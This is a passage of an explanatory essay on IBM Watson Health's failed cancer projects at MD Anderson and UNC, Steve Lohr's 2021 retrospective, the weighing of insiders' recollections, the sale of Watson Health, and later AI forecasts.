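The hospital then changed its electronic records system, and the Advisor was never updated to work with the new one. Its only data were therefore out of date, according to a University of Texas audit quoted in McCallion's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017). This is a more ordinary failure than being unable to understand medicine, and it could have stopped a much better system. Becker's Hospital Review's summary of Lohr's 2021 article emphasizes Watson's trouble with doctors' notes and patient histories more, which agrees with Chin's account.

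MD Anderson spent $62.1 million on the project. Best Practice AI, quoting Forbes, puts IBM's share at $39.2 million, more than twice the contract value the Journal had reported in 2014. Another $21.2 million went to the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers for a business plan. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) reported that the audit found MD Anderson had skirted the university system's purchasing rules. Chin had left the hospital before the project collapsed.

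The auditors said they were not giving an opinion on the system's scientific basis or how well it worked, so the audit is poor evidence about the quality of Watson's advice. IBM called the project a success and said MD Anderson could probably have deployed it, though the hospital would still have had to connect the system to its new records. IBM also gave another concordance figure, saying that the Advisor agreed with experts 90% of the time, according to the trade magazine MM&M.

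MD Anderson put the project on hold in late 2016 and looked for other contractors. Shane Greenstein, who later wrote a Harvard Business School case study of the project with Mel Martin and Sarkis Agaian, told Lohr that the partners had chosen "the highest bar possible" for an immature technology. According to the case study's abstract, the team discovered that its tool needed to fit better into the hospital's clinical work.

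### North Carolina and Watson for Genomics

UNC's collaboration also began badly. "We talked past each other for about a year," Norman Sharpless, the former head of its cancer center, told Lohr for the 2021 article. Each side hoped the other already knew which drugs worked for which mutations, according to Latus, writing for the university's alumni association. The UNC researchers wanted Watson to look at their patients' genomes and tell them which drugs to use. IBM wanted the cancer centers to supply data on what had worked, so that Watson could learn from it.

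Neil Hayes, a UNC oncologist, suggested giving Watson an easier task, keeping up with new research papers and clinical trials. UNC's molecular tumor board, a panel of about 20 experts, met weekly to look for drugs or trials that suited the mutations in patients' tumors, but its members could not read everything. Sharpless said IBM had taught Watson the job within two weeks.

UNC then tested Watson on 1,018 past cases, as Patel, Michelini and colleagues describe in *Enhancing Next-Generation Sequencing-Guided Cancer Care Through Cognitive Computing*. For each patient, Watson received the type of cancer and a list of the genetic changes in the tumor. It removed the changes that were probably harmless and looked for any that an approved or experimental drug might target. It then listed those drugs and any relevant trials that were recruiting. This took about three minutes per case.

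Watson flagged every genetic change that the board had considered "actionable", meaning it might guide treatment. It also proposed eight genes not on the board's list. A UNC committee accepted seven of them, and 323 patients, or 32%, had a mutation in at least one of the seven.

These results are almost certainly the source of the North Carolina figures in Lohr's October 2016 article. The accounts of that article say Watson recommended treatments, but in the published study, Watson and the board identified mutations that might matter rather than choosing treatments.

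Only 47 of the 323 patients, under 5% of the original 1,018, were people whose treatment might have changed. By the time of the analysis, 98 of the others had died, 145 had no evidence of disease, 29 were lost to follow-up and four had withdrawn from the study. UNC reported the findings to the 47 patients' doctors, but as far as the researchers knew, none of these patients joined a clinical trial because of the findings. The study did not measure whether anyone lived longer or felt better.

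The comparison also favored Watson because the board had reviewed the cases between 2011 and May 2015, while Watson analyzed them all in November 2015. For nearly a quarter of the 323 patients, the new finding depended on a trial that had opened in the month before Watson's analysis. Patel and colleagues respond that the board's list still lacked the eight genes in November, so the board had fallen behind.

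According to the study, new papers and trials keep changing UNC's list of genes, so adding the seven genes once and letting the board carry on as before would not have been enough. A person or program has to keep the list up to date. This is a good argument for software that tracks the literature, but it is a modest use for Watson compared with what IBM advertised.

Twelve of the study's 25 authors were IBM employees, and another had a consulting or advisory relationship with the company. The researchers still acknowledged that the newly flagged genes had not yet been shown to predict whether the proposed drugs would work, and that Watson might present doctors with too many options.

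Sharpless, who was also an author, was enthusiastic at the time. He told Latus that Nirali Patel, the pathologist who used the system, "plus Watson is better than 20 committed physicians drinking coffee", and that the board had more or less retired. In 2018, Kelly cited the 32% figure as evidence that Watson helped patients, without mentioning the 47. He also pointed out that the Department of Veterans Affairs had just extended its contract for Watson for Genomics, which had supported the care of nearly 3,000 veterans with stage 4 cancer. IBM discontinued the product in 2020. Advisory Board quotes Lohr's judgment that it had not proved "useful or flexible enough to be a winning product".

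## Lohr's 2021 retrospective and what followed

Lohr's retrospective on Watson appeared in July 2021, ten years after the *Jeopardy!* match. By then IBM had dropped Watson for Oncology and Watson for Genomics and was cutting back Watson Health. Lohr wrote that Watson "has not remade any industries", a line Arnold (2021) quotes in *The Gray Lady Grinds on Big Blue*. Most of his explanation came from current and former IBM managers, who said the company had chosen big, difficult projects over narrower ones it might have finished.

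### What IBM's managers told Lohr

Ferrucci's team had built Watson to find patterns in words and predict the right answer. He told Lohr that he had warned colleagues at the time of the match that it was not, in Lohr's summary, an "all-purpose answer box ready to take on the commercial world". According to Advisory Board, Ferrucci said nobody listened because "it wasn't the marketing message". He left IBM in 2012.

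Manoj Saxena, who had run the Watson business, called IBM's original goals laudable but unrealistic. He said the work had proved "far more difficult and time-consuming than anticipated".

Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, remembered recommending smaller "credibility demonstrations", such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug. Such a prediction is much easier to check than advice on treating cancer, because the patient either has the reaction or doesn't. "I was told I didn't understand," Kohn said.

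Fudzilla's *New York Times wades into Watson* (2021) repeats some insiders' complaint that IBM's senior executives came mostly from services and sales. These insiders thought people who had developed products might have seen that Watson was a powerful but limited machine for a quiz show.

Lohr also quoted Shane Greenstein, who called MD Anderson's project "such a high-risk path". Advisory Board wrongly describes Greenstein as a professor at MD Anderson, probably because he wrote a case study of the hospital's project. He teaches at Harvard Business School, as Harvard Graduate School of Design's *Shane M. Greenstein* confirms. The correction matters a little because a professor at MD Anderson would have been criticizing his own employer, with inside knowledge and possibly some resentment.

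### The case for Watson in 2021

Lohr also reported evidence in Watson's favor. At the Times's request, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence compared IBM's language software with that of Amazon, Google and Microsoft on standard tasks such as picking out the people and places in a text. Watson did as well as its rivals and sometimes better. "I was quite surprised," said Oren Etzioni, the institute's chief executive.

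IBM said that Watson had 40,000 customers in 20 industries, twice as many as four years before, and that they used it 140 million times a month, up from about 10 million two years earlier. Rob Thomas, the executive who had run Watson, said that "innovation is always a process" and that adoption was speeding up.

These figures show that companies had found uses for the software, but not how much they paid or whether IBM profited from it. Watson was now a set of tools for routine work in accounting, marketing and customer service. Anthem, the insurer that, as WellPoint, had been Watson's first paying customer, was using Watson Assistant to answer customers' questions automatically.

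Readers interpreted the article very differently. HealthExec's *AI news that drew views this week (July 19–23)* (2021) presented it as news that Watson was "alive, well" and under humbler leadership. Fudzilla accused the Times of favoring Apple and thought Lohr had undermined his own argument by admitting Watson's business was doing well. Telehealth & Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health's stumble and possible fall* accepted that the language software was good but called the result "Hardly a moonshot". Arnold complained that Lohr had left out the expensive manual work of training Watson, which experts had to keep doing after the system was running.

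Much of this disagreement arises because IBM used the name Watson for both the system that was supposed to transform cancer care, which had failed, and the software that answered an insurer's customers, which was doing fine. The Allen Institute's test is good evidence about the customer-service software, but it has almost no bearing on whether IBM could have built a useful cancer adviser.

### Can we trust what the insiders remembered?

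Lohr's sources spoke after the cancer products had failed, when it is easy to remember having had doubts. We can partly check their memories against what they said at the time.

Ferrucci's public statements were mixed. In October 2011 he told MD News that for professionals "just delivering an answer is not sufficient", which fits the warning he described to Lohr. But he also said the team had expected to make the technology general enough to move into other fields. In an op-ed for Fox News a year after the match, he wrote that Watson could offer doctors possible diagnoses, recommend tests and "suggest the most effective treatment", though he added that getting from the quiz show to doctors' offices would take some time.

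The op-ed includes a story about Ferrucci's father, who went into cardiac arrest on his 70th birthday. The hospital asked Ferrucci to sign a do-not-resuscitate form. He refused because the doctors were giving him general statistics instead of evidence about his father. His father then recovered with no sign of brain damage. In 2012 the story was an argument for Watson, because Ferrucci believed data analytics would have given the family better answers.

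He told it again in Aventine's podcast, after IBM had sold much of Watson Health. This time he used it to illustrate the difference between relying on statistical experience and reasoning about a particular person, and the host, Gary Marcus, explained that Watson was good at the statistics but could not do the reasoning. In this version, the recovery also took 24 hours instead of about 36. The retelling shows how the same events can come to support a different lesson once everyone knows how things turned out. None of this suggests that Ferrucci was being dishonest, since people do learn from failures.

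Kohn's public statements are harder to reconcile with what he told Lohr. In his February 2012 slides, *Clinical Decision Support*, he acknowledged that IBM had built Watson for *Jeopardy!* and that it needed training questions with known answers, but he also proposed more than a dozen uses in health care, including diagnosis, treatment options, second opinions and genomic analysis. When IBM announced its work with Memorial Sloan Kettering, Kohn called cancer care "exactly the type of grand challenge" Watson could help with, according to MC Press Online's *Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center Sees Huge Promise in IBM Watson*. In a talk covered in HealthLeaders' *IBM's Watson Heads for Clinics, Spurring Debate* (2013), he compared Watson to an experienced nurse who "whispers quietly over your shoulder".

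Kohn may still have argued for narrow demonstrations inside IBM. A company's scientist doesn't usually describe at a conference an argument he has lost with his bosses, so Kohn's public statements can't settle the question. Emails or minutes from 2012 could show whether he made the argument.

Saxena has the best support. IT Business Edge's account of the Wall Street Journal's January 2014 report identifies him as the executive who said the MD Anderson project had been "in a ditch", so he knew about at least some of the difficulties long before 2021. But according to eWeek's *IBM Stays the Course With Watson*, he was excited about IBM's coming advances and was investing alongside the company in startups. He left for a venture capital fund in February 2014, Fortune (2014) reported, so he didn't see the Watson Health years from the inside.

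Reports published before anyone knew the outcome are better evidence than any of these memories. In January 2014, MIT Technology Review reported that critics already thought IBM had moved too quickly to sell Watson. IBM's commercial teams did not seem to have approached cancer as rigorously as its researchers had approached the quiz. Doctors said Watson could consistently recommend correct treatments only when it received neatly structured data. Even then it was mostly reproducing written guidelines, which simpler software could also do. "You don't need Watson to do that," said Mark Kris of Memorial Sloan Kettering. The view that IBM had promised too much therefore predates the failure.

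### Too much ambition, or bad data?

Isaac Kohane, who chairs the biomedical informatics department at Harvard Medical School, puts more weight on data. He told Aventine that accessing and cleaning data is 80% of the work in machine learning, and that IBM did this badly. He also said that IBM had "barely" integrated real patients' data into its system, which fits STAT's findings about its training on invented cases.

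Kohane gave an example of how misleading medical data can be. A white man between 50 and 65 with a low white blood cell count has a less than 3% chance of dying within three years if his blood was tested at three in the afternoon, but a 53% chance if it was tested at three in the morning. The hour matters because people who have blood drawn in the middle of the night are usually in a hospital and seriously ill. For 63% of the laboratory tests that Kohane's group studied, the time and place of the test predicted more than its result did. A program trained on such records without information about how hospitals work could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

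Kohane's explanation accounts for some things that the managers' doesn't. Kohn's drug-reaction project was narrow, but it would have needed data on patients' medicines, test results and histories, much of it from the same messy records that Watson couldn't handle elsewhere. A smaller goal might have made this problem solvable, but it would not have removed it.

A useful comparison is the work of Suchi Saria, a medical AI researcher who runs the startup Bayesian Health. She worked on a single problem, detecting sepsis, a dangerous overreaction to infection, early. Her team first had to work out which past patients had had sepsis, because billing codes were a poor guide. They then had to make the system work in emergency rooms, where doctors may have very little data about a new patient, and deliver its alerts through the records software that staff already used.

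In a two-year study that began at five hospitals in 2018, the system identified 82% of sepsis cases and cut the time before patients received antibiotics by almost two hours. Saria's team estimated that the system reduced deaths by about 18%. The study was not a randomized trial, and Saria has a commercial interest in the result. Still, her team tried to measure whether patients survived, which the studies of agreement between Watson and doctors did not. Even her narrow goal took eight years of work, much of it on data.

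Good data would not have been enough either. Watson for Genomics worked from tidy lists of mutations, yet it never became useful enough to keep. Kohane's account probably better explains why Watson struggled with patients' records. The managers' account better explains why IBM took on so many medical projects, and sold some of them, before showing that any of them worked. The two accounts are compatible, and Kohane himself thought the expectations were "completely out of sync" with the facts.

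Others have suggested different causes. Telehealth & Telecare Aware argues that IBM bought successful health-data companies and did not know what to do with them, so their businesses shrank. In IMD's *IBM's stalled ambitions with Watson show AI isn't elementary* (2022), Carlos Cordon and Amin Kaboli blame the differences between the settings where IBM wanted to use Watson, and think AI can work when given a focused task. Datamation's *The Logic Behind IBM's Watson Healthcare Exit* blames bureaucracy and concludes that IBM got tired of fighting it. Bureaucracy surely slowed IBM down, but it doesn't explain why doctors who used Watson for Oncology found its advice unhelpful.

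### The sale of Watson Health

IBM was already considering selling Watson Health when Lohr's retrospective appeared. In February 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that the business had about $1 billion in annual revenue but was losing money. HIStalk's *Monday Morning Update 2/22/21* (2021) cites a former executive who called the acquisitions that built it a "bet the ranch" move.

On January 21, 2022, IBM agreed to sell the unit's data and analytics products to the investment firm Francisco Partners. Francisco Partners' announcement (2022) lists MarketScan, a collection of health-care data for researchers, along with Micromedex, medical imaging software and several other products. The companies did not disclose the price. According to SiliconANGLE's *IBM sells assets from Watson Health business to Francisco Partners* (2022), Axios had reported that IBM wanted at least $1 billion. At close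 to that price, IBM would have recovered about a quarter of the $4 billion it had spent on acquisitions, though the comparison is rough because the sale did not cover exactly what IBM had bought.

Casey Ross of STAT told Aventine that "Watson was sold for its parts", meaning the data and not the AI. This gives some support to Lohr's 2016 view that rivals can't easily copy a large pool of data, because the data was still worth buying after IBM had failed to turn it into a successful medical AI business.

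In June 2022 the new owners named the company Merative. It would be based in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and led by Gerry McCarthy, who had run another Francisco Partners company, according to Citeline's *IBM Divests Watson Health Assets To Focus On Cloud And AI Businesses*. Watson Health is now cited mostly as a warning. For example, a later Telehealth & Telecare Aware item on the bankruptcy of the clinic chain Carbon Health names Watson Health as an earlier company on the same "path of inevitable failure".

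IBM kept the Watson name and in 2023 launched watsonx, a platform for companies that want to build and run their own AI models. In 2025, according to a one-sentence summary in the journalist database Prowly, Lohr reported that IBM would cut thousands of workers as it moved toward faster-growing businesses, including AI consulting and software. IBM's remaining AI business is therefore closer to the office tools of 2021 than to its ambitious medical projects.

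### Lohr's later reporting and the AI boom

Prowly also lists two articles from 2025 on questions that had come up with Watson. In "Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon", Lohr reported that experts had expected AI to take radiologists' jobs, but at the Mayo Clinic it had been "more friend than foe". In "Companies Are Pouring Billions Into A.I. It Has Yet to Pay Off", he reported that executives were betting on big gains in efficiency but had so far seen little effect on profits.

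The radiology article has held up well. The best-known version of the forecast came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who thought hospitals should stop training radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks it as missed. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, published on the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) reports that Hinton has admitted the mistake. Bolt concludes that AI makes workers more productive without eliminating jobs, though one profession is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

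The disappointment in radiology was different from the one with Watson, though. Many doctors who tried Watson for Oncology did not find it useful, while at Mayo, by Lohr's account, the AI was useful and the radiologists kept their jobs anyway. The number of radiologists is therefore not a measure of how well AI reads scans.

The article on corporate spending is harder to judge. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Expert forecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies reached $100 billion by July, ten times the annual revenue Rometty had hoped Watson would bring in after a decade. But revenue measures what customers spend on AI, and Lohr was reporting on what they got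 back. Companies can pay a great deal for something well before it improves their profits, as some of Watson's customers found.

Forecasters were even further off about what AI could do. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to such a problem in September 2026. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

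This is a problem for anyone who concluded from Watson that AI companies always exaggerate. According to Todd, company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen within six months usually took between six and 18. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had forecast the progress in mathematics in 2025. Marcus, whose podcast used Watson to argue for more skepticism about corporate hype, had dismissed that forecast as "pure fantasy."

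AI Forecast Ledger's results look much worse for the optimists, since only one of its five settled forecasts came true. But five is a tiny sample, and the site picks the "loudest" predictions and counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss. Todd's comparison is broader and more informative about the pace of progress, although he was partly grading himself.

In 2021, Lohr predicted that AI's spread through the economy would be "more step-by-step evolution than cataclysmic revolution". So far that has been about right. Todd notes that AI had not had large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026, which is what most forecasters had expected. At the end of 2025, AI was assisting with 5.7% of work tasks, a small share but more than the 4% most forecasters had predicted. Todd forecasts 12% for 2027.
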